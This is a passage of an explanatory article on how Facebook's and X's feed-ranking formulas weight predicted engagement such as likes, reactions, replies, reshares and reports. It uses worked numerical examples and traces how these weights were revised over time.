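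The two uses can put posts in different orders even if the numbers are identical. Suppose that a friend of the person with the new job also comes across the political attack. For the job post, the model predicts a 20% chance of a like, 5% of a reaction and 2% of a significant comment. For the attack, it predicts 3%, 4% and 6%, plus a 1% chance of a reshare without text. The scores are

new job: 1 × (0.20 + 5 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.02) = 1.05

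political attack: 0.3 × (0.03 + 5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.06) = 0.62

The job post ranks first for this user, although the attack collected more MSI points in total. The metric counts everyone's interactions, while the ranking score is calculated for one user, who may be much closer to one author than to the other. Without the multiplier, the attack would score 2.08 and rank first.

Narayanan asks why the formula needs a multiplier. If users prefer posts from friends, the model should learn this from their behavior, and the predicted probabilities will already reflect it. He interprets the multiplier as a deliberate choice to favor friends and family, even if this reduces short-term engagement, in the hope of greater long-term satisfaction. If he is right, the company chose this number based on a view about what the feed is for, and could not have derived it from predictions of engagement.

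Being friends on Facebook is an imperfect sign of closeness, though. In a May 2018 presentation that Cameron and colleagues published, an employee argued that ranking had made friendship on Facebook less meaningful. The employee's reasoning was that the ranker rarely shows people posts from friends with whom they share no interests, so they can accept another friend with almost no effect on their feeds. Some other employees disagreed in the comments. If the argument is right, a multiplier that favors friends also favors many people the user barely knows.

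### Credit for interactions further down the chain

The ranker also had a term called downstream MSI. Hagey and Horwitz explain that it raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that other people would comment on or share the post as it passed down a chain of reshares.

A simplified example shows how large this credit can become. A user sees some news from a friend, which she has a 0.1% chance of resharing, and a rumor, which she has a 2% chance of resharing. Suppose each reshare reaches 100 people, who reshare the post at the same rate as she does, and 1% of them write a significant comment. The first 100 people then contribute 100 × 0.01 × 30 = 30 points.

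Two of the 100 people who see the rumor pass it on, so the next round contributes 60 points and the one after that 120. Over three rounds, the expected downstream credits in the first user's feed are

rumor: 0.02 × (30 + 60 + 120) = 4.2

friend's news: 0.001 × (30 + 3 + 0.3) = 0.033

The rumor was 20 times as likely to get a reshare from any one person, but its downstream credit is more than 100 times as large. Facebook's model presumably learned its predictions from past chains and did not calculate them this way. But because reshares compound along a chain, any accurate prediction would have to reflect that.

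The other terms in the formula concern what the user will do with a post, so they have at least some relation to her interests. But downstream MSI can put a post at the top of her feed because of what strangers may do after she reshares it. This is hard to reconcile with the survey in which people placed little value on having their own posts reshared.

Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", according to Hagey and Horwitz. A term that favored posts with long chains of reshares would therefore tend to favor this content, although no one had chosen to promote it.

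The *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* note confirms that downstream MSI was part of the ranker as well as a way of thinking about the metric. The note proposed a one-month test in countries at risk of violence that would "remove the value of this model in ranking" for all content. Facebook had by then removed it only for posts that its software classified as being about civic matters or health, and the software missed many civic posts in those countries. The note also proposed judging the test partly by MSI, so Facebook would have used the metric to help evaluate the removal of a model that predicted it.

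### Why halving a billion points demotes nothing

According to Nieman Lab, a few posts on Facebook had ranking scores as high as a billion. The points table can't produce such a number by itself. A probability is never more than 1, so a post that was certain to draw every interaction in the Journal's table would score 1 + 3 × 5 + 4 × 30 = 136 before any multiplier. Facebook may have used a different scale or multiplied the score by other factors. Downstream predictions could also have contributed, because they are estimates of the number of interactions, which has no upper limit. In the rumor example, each round adds twice as many points as the one before.

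High scores became a problem when Facebook tried to demote harmful posts by cutting their scores in half. Halving a post's score puts it below another post only if its original score was less than twice the other's. Suppose the other posts in a feed all score 200. A harmful post that scores 300 would drop to 150 and fall to the bottom. If it scored 1 billion, it would still have 500 million after halving and stay at the top, and it would take 23 halvings to bring it below 200.

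Halving scores pushed most of the affected posts far down users' feeds, but it failed on posts with extreme scores, which were the ones the ranker placed highest. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. The 20% cut in Narayanan's simulation had a drastic effect because it directly lowered the chance that people would see the post, whereas Facebook lowered a score, which changes what people see only if the post moves down the list. Facebook could have avoided the problem by capping scores before halving them, or by moving demoted posts down a fixed number of places.

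### What Facebook measured after the launch

Tests in August 2018 showed that MSI had largely done what managers wanted. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook fell, as the company had predicted, and that the number of people using it each day mostly improved. They also report that the decline in comments slowed, though managers had hoped to reverse it.

A later internal note gives a different account of time spent. According to Metz, the November 2019 note described MSI as "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018 and listed increases in likes and comments between users, daily use, revenue and time spent looking at News Feeds. The two accounts may be compatible, because the earlier one covers time on the whole service in tests up to August, while the note covers time in the feed over the full year, during which Facebook added more video in some countries. If the later note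 is right, the change did not require the sacrifice in time spent that Zuckerberg had announced, at least in the feed.

The results also varied by country. In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. According to the 2019 note, Facebook could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more videos. By the end of September 2018, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of the two. By early 2019, Metz reports, the ranking team no longer thought MSI was a good way to increase sessions and expected better results from ranking public content. The team was judging MSI by whether it brought people back to Facebook more often, which is closer to the internal reason for the change than to the public one.

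Facebook found some of the benefits Zuckerberg had promised. Posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz write that the weight on comments and reshares outweighed these benefits, and complaints from BuzzFeed and European political parties soon supported that view. Before those complaints, in the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users about their feeds, and many said the quality had gone down. This was around the time of the tests in which daily use mostly improved.

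## How Facebook revised its weights

Facebook cut the weight of emoji reactions three times in under three years. A reaction counted as much as five likes when MSI launched, four likes later in 2018, and one and a half in early 2020. In September 2020 the company decided to give the angry face a weight of zero. An employee had raised the main objection to the original weight before the launch.

### From five likes to zero

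Facebook added love, haha, wow, sad and angry to the like button in 2016. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report on the Haugen documents, explains that Facebook gave these reactions more weight than likes because choosing an emoji takes an extra step, which the company took as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression. In 2017, Facebook publicly said that reactions counted just "a little more than likes". The company also tended to give very high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. The weight for live video could go as high as 600 times, which staff later said had helped several low-quality videos go viral extremely fast. Facebook capped it at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

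Late that year an employee asked colleagues, "to play devil's advocate", whether the weighting would give News Feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". Nieman Lab reproduced the question from a screenshot. The employee suggested that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes from friends, whereas a headline about Steve Bannon punching Hillary Clinton would get angry reactions and so perhaps five times the distribution. Colleagues replied that this was possible, but that the company was working hard not to promote posts that solicit engagement.

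Such an exchange shows that somebody foresaw the problem, but the people who set the weight may never have considered it. In an interview for Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff said that anyone could post about anything on the company's internal message boards, and that most of the people commenting had no part in the decisions they discussed. Memos that announce new weights are firmer evidence.

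Facebook cut the weight to four likes in 2018. Merrill and Oremus write that the new weight applied to all the emoji reactions, and Metz cites an internal note from December 2019, when they all still had the same weight. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, a critique of the Post's report, appears to be mistaken in describing the 2018 change as a cut to the angry face alone.

By then researchers had evidence against treating all reactions alike. In November 2019 they reported that angry, haha and wow reactions were more frequent on civic and health posts containing misinformation, toxicity, low-quality news or anti-vaccine material than on other civic and health posts. The meaning of a reaction also varied. According to the December note, people in Myanmar find a haha insulting on a post that isn't a joke. The angry face was ambiguous everywhere. Zuckerberg had once told a user who wanted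 a way to show dislike to click on it, but the ranker treated that click as a reason to show more posts of the same kind.

Facebook had already introduced a separate demotion in April 2019 for posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions, although the documents don't make clear where it applied or what effect it had. An angry reaction could therefore raise a post's score through the weight and help lower it through the demotion.

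From July 2019, staff proposed cutting the weights of several reactions to that of a like, or to zero. A later version kept love and sad at four times the weight of a like because they seemed safer. The change would have been easy to make, and an employee thought it raised fewer policy concerns than detecting toxic comments. But senior managers would have had to be "comfortable with the principle of different values for different reaction types". Facebook dropped the worldwide version at the last minute. In early 2020, it lowered all the reactions together, to a weight of 1.5. When a researcher asked why they were still equal, a colleague answered that the caution was about "imposing judgement on different emotions' values".

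Employees made a case for caution, pointing out that anger is a "core human emotion" and that posts which provoke it might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. But equal weights impose a judgment too, since they make a click on the angry face as good a reason to promote a post as a click on the heart. Facebook could have set this weight without judging the worth of anger, by asking people who clicked the angry face whether they wanted to see more posts like that one. The research that Merrill and Oremus describe as leading to the 2020 cut instead looked at the reactions people received, and found that they disliked getting angry ones on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers.

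In July 2020 researchers reported that haha was the most common reaction to civic posts, and that the more hahas a civic post had, the less its viewers considered it trustworthy, important or good for their community. The proposal from that month's discussions set only the angry face to zero. According to a document Metz quotes, the team had talked to "Comms", presumably the communications department, about whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", so how the number would look in public influenced the choice.

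Facebook announced the new weights internally in September and planned to introduce them around October 1. It also stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments. Until then, according to Merrill and Oremus, a comment containing only a full stop had been worth 15 likes.

| Value in likes | Love | Sad | Haha and wow | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
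| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Autumn 2020 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

The published accounts differ on the last row. Merrill and Oremus report that love and sad both rose to two likes. Other journalists who saw the documents give two likes each for love and "care", a reaction Facebook had added that April, and one like each for sad, haha and wow. The two groups may have worked from different versions of the plan. Techdirt puts haha and wow at 1.5, perhaps because the Post didn't mention a further change to them. All the accounts give angry zero and love two.

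### What happened when anger stopped counting

After Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. According to one of the documents, people were as active on Facebook as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off after all.

They don't report how large the reductions were, or whether the data scientists tested the zero weight separately from the other changes planned for that autumn. It is also less surprising that activity held up given how little angry reactions added to posts' scores by then. Each was worth only 1.5 likes, and a 2020 document counted 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so angry reactions contributed about 1% as many points as likes did. Facebook might have lost more engagement by cutting the weight from five to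 zero in 2018, but it would presumably also have kept more misinformation out of people's feeds.

The revision also affected the success metric, MSI, because new weights change its total even if users behave as before. A team could therefore miss or meet its target only because the weights had changed, unless its goal was restated. In the September announcement, Facebook told staff that they probably wouldn't need to restate their goals, but could discuss it if the metric jumped a lot.

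### Did the formula favor anger?

Techdirt objected mainly to the Post's headline, which gave five points for anger and one for a like. Readers could easily conclude that Facebook had put anger above happier emotions, but love, haha, wow and sad were also worth five points. Wolfe (2021), in the Reason magazine article *If You Think Facebook Is Full of Dubious Outrage-Bait*, adds that people used love 11 billion times a week and angry 429 million times. She quotes a tweet by Byrne Hobart, who inferred that love was about 25 times as important as anger in deciding what people saw.

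The objection is right about the average post. At five points each, love reactions would contribute 55 billion points a week and angry reactions about 2 billion, alongside 63 billion from likes, so angry reactions would make up less than 2% of the three combined. (The counts date from 2020, when the weights were already lower, so the sums only illustrate the proportions.) The objection also corrects a misunderstanding, because Facebook never gave anger a higher weight than love.

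But the order of a feed depends on how posts differ from each other, and angry reactions are concentrated on some posts. The next table compares three invented posts. It lists the likes, love reactions and angry reactions that the model predicts per 1,000 times each post is shown, and the points each post gets under three sets of weights.

| Post | Likes | Love | Angry | All reactions at 5 | All reactions at 1.5 | Love at 2, angry at 0 |
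|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Friend's wedding plans | 20 | 4 | 0 | 40 | 26 | 28 |
| False story about a crime | 20 | 1 | 10 | 75 | 36.5 | 22 |

With every reaction at five points, the false story ranks first. Cutting every reaction to 1.5 points halves its score but leaves it in first place. Only the wedding post falls, dropping below the holiday photo. Any equal weight above zero keeps the false story above the wedding post, because the two have the same number of likes and the false story draws more reactions in total. To reverse their order, Facebook would have to weight love and anger differently, which it refused to do until September 2020.

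Real feeds probably contained posts like the false story, since researchers had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. Hobart calculated that angry reactions had little influence on average, but their weight could still decide how those posts ranked. The published findings don't show how many of those posts ranked where they did because of the weight.

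Wolfe also quotes a defense of the high weights, which is that rarer reactions are stronger signals. A rare reaction may well show that someone felt strongly about a post, but not that they wanted to see more like it. She makes a better argument about justified anger, citing videos of police abuse and the suppression of protest in Hong Kong. Someone who clicks the angry face on such a video may think that others should see it, and a weight of zero discards that signal. The loss is limited, however, because a weight of zero doesn't subtract points, and the video still earns them when people like, comment on or reshare it.

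### Reshares and the condition Zuckerberg set

Staff also tried to limit reshares, which were worth up to 30 likes at launch. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which are reshared posts seen by people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the data scientist argued that harmful posts could go viral before Facebook caught them. Publishers and political operatives had also told the company that they relied more on negativity because recent changes favored reshares.

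Facebook could apply this rule without deciding whether Ana's claim is true. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* note describes this as a major advantage, calling such measures "content-agnostic" and more defensible than decisions about individual posts. It proposes testing three measures. The first would remove downstream MSI, the ranking term for interactions expected further down a chain of reshares. The second would demote posts two or more reshares away from the original. The third, a "speed limit", would slow down posts that were moving quickly along a chain. The test would divide 3% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States among the three measures, with another 1% as a control group.

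A colleague asked whether the link between reshare depth and misinformation held in those countries, since the available data came only from the United States. A staff member replied that Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and that inflammatory content had decreased as a result. That is some evidence that the measure works outside the US, although a rule that ignores content must also slow accurate warnings that strangers pass to each other.

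Other employees wanted to act against pages that gained reach through "manufactured virality". TIME reports that these pages accounted for nearly two-thirds of page-related misinformation but less than a fifth of all views of pages' content. The employees said a crackdown would affect only reshares of unoriginal content. They expected no change in how often people logged in each day or how many likes they gave to other posts. When they presented the idea to Zuckerberg, he nevertheless appeared to discourage further research.

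The proposal to reduce downstream MSI got further. Early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then presented Zuckerberg with a proposal to extend it to other kinds of content. In an April 2020 memo about the meeting, she wrote that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". He was open to testing the idea, she wrote, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

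This condition was hard to meet because removing a term that favored posts likely to draw comments and reshares would probably reduce both. If a false rumor no longer reaches strangers who would have argued under it, MSI falls by up to 9 points, at the 2018 values, for each lost comment. MSI doesn't include the benefit of keeping the rumor from spreading. Staff could measure that benefit separately, but the condition, as Stepanov reported it, didn't specify how much less misinformation would make up for a given loss of MSI.

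Her memo is one participant's summary, and the word "material" allows for a small loss of MSI. Zuckerberg also let the reduction stand where the danger seemed greatest, for civic and health posts and in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. Lars Backstrom, by then a vice president of engineering, defended the general approach to Hagey and Horwitz. He said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems as efficiently as possible. But that team had made the proposal that Zuckerberg would not launch if it lowered MSI too much.

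The change to the angry face, five months later, would probably have met his condition, since users' activity didn't fall. But more than a year passed between the first proposals to cut the weight of particular reactions and the decision to do it. The possible loss of engagement was therefore not the only obstacle, and reluctance to rank emotions also delayed the change.

### Political posts since 2021

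In 2021 Facebook began to reduce political content in the feed after users said they wanted to see less of it. Facebook's *Political Content in Feeds* (2021), a post updated as the tests went on, announced a change to the weights on August 31. Facebook was "gradually expanding some tests" that put less emphasis on how likely a user was to comment on or share political content. Engadget's *Facebook will reduce political content in the News Feed starting today* reported that Facebook put more emphasis on other predictions, such as how likely people were to give negative feedback on posts about politics and current events. Axios' *Scoop* adds that survey responses would count for more, and that publishers with a lot of political content could lose traffic. Facebook was also extending its wider tests on political content to Costa Rica, Sweden, Spain and Ireland, and it added more countries in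 October.

Hagey and Horwitz present the August 2021 change as similar to Stepanov's proposal, which Zuckerberg had turned down almost a year and a half before. Stepanov's proposal would have reduced the credit for interactions further down the chain on all content, whereas the 2021 change reduced the weight of the viewer's own predicted comments and shares, and only on political posts. The weight wₖ now depended on the subject of the post as well as on the action, so a comment expected under a political post could count for less than an equally likely comment under a recipe.

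That departed further from equal treatment than lowering the weight of the angry face. Backstrom said Facebook had decided that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The new rule also made the definition of a political post more important, because comments on a political argument keep their full weight if the software doesn't classify it as political. Staff had already reported this weakness in at-risk countries, where Facebook had cut downstream MSI only for posts that its software classified as civic or health-related.

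In January 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, called its earlier reduction of political content a blunt approach and said it would phase this content back in. It would treat political posts from the people and pages a user follows more like any other post, ranking them by signals such as what the user likes and views. It would also recommend more political content to people whose behavior suggested that they wanted it. These signals can be ambiguous, as the angry face was, because someone may look at a political post for a long time out of interest or dismay.

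The announcement included no weights. Meta publicly describes the types of predictions that generally affect ranking most, but without the weights an outsider in 2026 can't tell whether a predicted comment on a political post counts as much as it did before August 2021. The company also didn't say in the announcement whether the 2020 limits on downstream credit for civic and health posts still apply.

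## The weights X has published

X is the only large platform that has published the weights in its ranking formula. It first did so on March 31, 2023, when it was still called Twitter and Elon Musk had recently bought it. Narayanan wrote in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that no major social media company had done this before. Engineers changed the weights often and stored them outside the code that Twitter released that day, so Twitter had to publish them in a separate file.

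### The 2023 table

Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* lists ten predictions about what a user will do with a post:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost (X's word for a reshare) | 1 |
| Open the conversation and stay at least two minutes | 10 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply to a post | 11 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 |
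| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply, and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
| Ask to see less, or mute or block the author | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

Twitter had already changed the table once. An early analysis from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, reported that a reply weighed as much as 27 reposts. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that Twitter then replaced its first set of weights. The weight of a reply apparently fell by half.

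The bonus for the author engaging with a reply may have mattered more than the reply itself. If authors engage with one reply in five, each expected reply adds 13.5 points, and the chance that the author engages with it adds another 0.2 × 75 = 15.

Narayanan approved of two features of the table. The heavy weight on negative feedback let users improve their feeds by telling Twitter what they didn't want. The formula also seemed to ignore whether a user would pause over a post while scrolling, and he thought rewarding such pauses would promote trashy content that people can't help looking at. X has since added viewing time to the formula.

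### From the new ranker to the August 2026 weights

Musk had promised to keep the published code up to date, but Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* says X didn't. In January 2026 X published the code of a new ranker, which Musk said had been "purely AI" since November. One component, Thunder, supplies posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, finds posts from other accounts and predicts how the user will respond to each candidate post. The code's documentation, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), describes the prediction model as a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) based on xAI's Grok.

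Outside researchers told Engadget that the January release didn't offer the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). X updated the code in May, but helloai found that the file with the numerical weights was still missing (*X just open sourced its algorithm*). Outsiders could therefore see which predictions the ranker added up, but not how much each one counted.

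X published the numbers on August 13, 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), gives these values, to which the table adds their ratio to a like:

| Predicted action | Weight | Value in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Open an outside link | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.8 |
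| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Share through the ordinary share function | 2 | 4 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 8 |
| Reply, quote or share by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 | 40 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −62.4 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
| Report | −234 | −468 |

Business Today gives the weight of a follow as 8, but it is more likely to be 4. A like has a weight of 0.5, so a follow with a weight of 4 is worth eight likes, and the magazine probably mistook this ratio for the weight. It seems to have made a similar mistake with a copied link, which it says has 80 times the weight of a like. A copied link has a weight of 20, so the correct ratio is 20/0.5 = 40. Dividing by 0.5 a second time gives 80.

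A repost was worth two likes in both 2023 and 2026. Over the same period, the value of a reply fell from 27 likes to 10, and the penalty for a report shrank from 738 likes to 468. The size of a weight depends partly on how often users take the action, so these changes don't necessarily mean that X cares less about replies or reports.

### Why a report has such a large weight

On August 14, after misleading claims about reports had spread, X's engineers added an explanation to the code. They wrote that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score.

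If a user has a 2% chance of liking an average post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to the score and the report subtracts 234 × 0.00002 = 0.0047. The report term is less than half as large as the like term, despite its much larger weight. With a weight of −0.5, the report would subtract only 0.00001, and even a post with a hundred times the usual chance of a report would lose just 0.001.

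An action's average contribution is its weight times its base rate, so engineers who wanted every action to contribute equally would set each weight in inverse proportion to the action's base rate. X evidently didn't do exactly that for reports, since a ratio of more than 1,000 between the base rates would require a weight below −500.

X has published the weights but not the base rates, and an outsider would need both to work out how much X wants an action to count. A mute, for example, has nearly twice the weight of a block. X may consider a mute the more important warning, or users may mute less often than they block, and an outsider can't tell which from the weights alone. The same is true of a copied link, which has four times the weight of a direct message.

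*Engagement Weight Calculator*, by ernests, gives a similar account of the older code, in which common actions had low weights. But it describes the weights in use when it was written as tuned for business goals such as time on the platform, depth of conversation and user retention. The frequency of each action explains why some weights are hundreds of times larger than others, but other reasons could still double or halve a weight.

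### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

X's ranker multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take the corresponding action. X's documentation, as quoted by PostEverywhere, explains that the weights "do not scale the raw engagement counts". When X published the weights, people misread them by dividing the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. On the day of the release, Malk warned in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that one report "can destroy your entire post".

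The ranker calculates a separate score for each viewer by applying the weights to that viewer's predicted probability of each action, not to the post's total likes and reports. If the weights applied to those totals, a post with 400 likes and one report would score 400 × 0.5 − 234 = −34, and the single report would push it far down everyone's feed. The next table uses invented probabilities for two viewers and includes only three actions.

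| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First viewer | 4% | 1% | 0.001% | 0.068 |
| Second viewer | 1% | 1% | 0.05% | −0.062 |

The first viewer's score is 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.00001, or about 0.068. The second viewer's report probability is only one in 2,000, but it subtracts 0.117 from the score, more than the like and reply terms add combined. The same post, with 400 likes and one report, can therefore rank high for one person and near the bottom for the other.

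The ratio of 468 holds for probabilities. An increase of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of a report cancels an increase of 4.68 percentage points in the chance of a like. Predicted reports can therefore affect a post's score a great deal, but mainly for viewers who seem likely to report it.

An actual report can still affect later predictions. According to Antipov, X says that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and that it counts for ranking only if the post appeared in the reporting user's home feed. If people open a post from a link shared in a group chat and report it, their reports shouldn't have the same effect as reports from the home feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports might still influence moderation or other systems outside the formula.

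### Replies, quarrels and friends

Like Facebook's points for comments, X's weight of 5 for a reply is the same whether the reply is friendly or hostile. If a post has a 3% chance of drawing a reply, it gets 0.15 points, as much as it would get from a 30% chance of a like. A hostile reader may also be more likely to mute or block the author, which would lower the score. But somebody who enjoys arguing may do neither, and the ranker then has no reason in the formula to prefer a friendly exchange. (404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes fights in the replies as a source of engagement on X.)

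X changed the reply weight for one kind of relationship and explained why. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, its head of product, announced a boost for posts between people who follow each other. He said the ranker had been missing data about these relationships, so friends appeared less often in users' replies. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reports that he thought this made the reply section feel "more like a battleground".

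According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the ranker in the code published in August adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts when two people follow each other. Presumably, friends who see more of each other's posts will also reply to them more often.

Facebook's multiplier for closeness applied to the whole score, whereas X's bonus applies only to predicted replies. The bonus adds 0.015 points to a friend's post with a 0.1% chance of a reply and 0.3 points to one with a 2% chance. A friend's family photo may therefore gain much less than a friend's provocative political opinion.

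### Changes to the score after the sum

Several other numbers affect the order of posts after the ranker adds up the predictions. If a post's total is negative, the ranker moves that total into a narrow band just above zero, below the scores of all posts with nonnegative totals. Without this step, multiplying a negative score by a later discount of 0.75 would raise it.

The discount multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from an account the user doesn't follow, or if it is a reply or repost from an account the user does follow. A post from an account the user doesn't follow therefore needs a score at least a third higher to rank above an original post from a followed account. Like Facebook's multiplier for closeness, the discount favors followed accounts more than the predictions alone would.

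The ranker also lowers the scores of further posts by the same author. The second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. These figures fit the formula

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

where n is the number of posts by that author already counted, so the multiplier never falls below 0.25. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the 15th or 16th place in the feed. None of these decisions appears in the table of engagement weights, though each can change which post a user sees first.

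In 2023 the code included a similar multiplier for subscribers to Twitter Blue, the company's paid service, which multiplied their posts' scores by two to four. Narayanan warned against treating that as a two- to fourfold increase in reach, since a higher score matters only if it moves a post above others in the ranking. Engagement from the people who then see the post can make the final effect larger or smaller than the multiplier.

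### What the published code leaves out

The August release was much more complete than the earlier ones. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* cites an estimate that the public code grew 10 to 15 times. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X had given early access to outside researchers, who trained and ran Phoenix themselves. X also began testing a tool that shows some users which labels may be limiting the visibility of their accounts or posts.

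Running the code doesn't reproduce anyone's feed. The probabilities come from a model trained on X's records of user behavior, and X supplies synthetic data for experiments. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, lists the live model's learned parameters, the ad auction and some of the cutoffs for safety rules among the things X withheld. X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that bad actors could use them to avoid detection.

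This gap is serious because the rankings depend heavily on the learned predictions. Narayanan argued in 2023 that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. Twitter couldn't release the trained models or their data without violating users' privacy, so he considered the gap an inherent limit of publishing code. He placed some hope in the audits required by the European Union's Digital Services Act.

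Outsiders also can't check the accuracy of the predictions, which matters most for actions with large weights because the weight multiplies any error. Suppose the model predicts a report probability of 0.02% when the true figure is 0.01%. That error takes 0.023 points off the score, as much as lowering the predicted chance of a like by almost five percentage points. Rare actions also give the model fewer examples to learn from.

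### Predicting reading time

Viewing time has the smallest positive weight that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes, at 0.004 per second, but it can still matter. If the model expects a user to look at a post for five seconds, the term adds 0.02 points, twice as much as a 2% chance of a like. Viewing time can add more because a user spends at least a moment on almost every post, while the probability of a like is low. These figures assume that the ranker uses plain seconds. If it rescales them first, the contribution could be quite different.

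In October 2026 Musk announced two changes involving reading time. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* describes one as a ranking model that predicts viewing time more accurately. The other is a retrieval model, which helps select posts before the final ranking by looking for ones that people are likely to read to the end. According to the article, Musk didn't make clear whether X had introduced the changes for all users, and X hadn't disclosed how much influence the models would have relative to its other signals.

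X could reorder feeds this way without changing any published weight. If the old model predicted about 5 seconds for every post, viewing time would hardly affect the order. If a better model predicted 2 seconds for one post and 12 for another, the second would get 0.04 more points for viewing time, the same increase it would get if its chance of a like were 8 percentage points higher.

The two models may also favor different posts. Total viewing time favors a long thread that holds readers for 12 seconds even if they never finish it, while completion favors a joke they finish in two seconds. YouTube faced this choice in 2012 and chose minutes watched over the fraction of each video watched. X seems to want both, and it hasn't said how it will balance them.

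Neither measure distinguishes a useful explanation from a provocative false claim that keeps people reading. Better predictions won't necessarily solve this. Stanford University (2026) reports that X's feed moved further from users' stated values as the software got better at predicting their behavior. Musk also said that the time users actively spend on X was growing exponentially, but nobody has independently verified his figures or shown that the new models caused the growth.

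### Are the published weights the ones in use?

Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said in August that anyone could now look at the ranking code the company uses every day. Twitter could not have claimed as much for its older public code, which listed every weight as a placeholder of 0.0. According to ernests, engineers could set the real values anywhere between −10,000 and 10,000 without releasing new code. In the August release, some settings for promoting new authors depend on which experimental group a user is in, so users may get different numbers even if the published code matches the code X runs.

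By December 2026, some of the weights had changed. Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. He also found new labels for posts that fish for replies, and a rule that such posts should get no points for predicted replies. The public code didn't include the final switch for this rule, so he couldn't confirm that the rule was active. No one has independently confirmed his reading of the code.

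The weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72, which Mick describes as a larger penalty. Measured in likes, the penalty fell from 86.4 to 78.7 because the like weight grew faster. The weight for copying a link stayed at 20, so its value fell from 40 likes to about 28.

The weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 to −47.52 in late September and to −52.272 in mid-October, increasing in size by exactly 10% each time. The latest step, from −53.07 to −55.72, is an increase of almost exactly 5%. Recalculating the weight from how often users click "not interested" would be unlikely to produce such round percentages. More likely, somebody decided to increase the weight by 10%, did it again a few weeks later, and then made smaller adjustments.

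## How engineers tune weights and what the tuning leaves out

An engineer who raises a penalty by 10%, as somebody at X seems to have done twice, can't calculate beforehand what the change will do, because the effect depends on how millions of people respond to slightly different feeds. Companies therefore test weights on real users and keep the ones that do well. Some companies have automated this search, but people still have to decide which results count as doing well.

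### From a first guess to a launch decision

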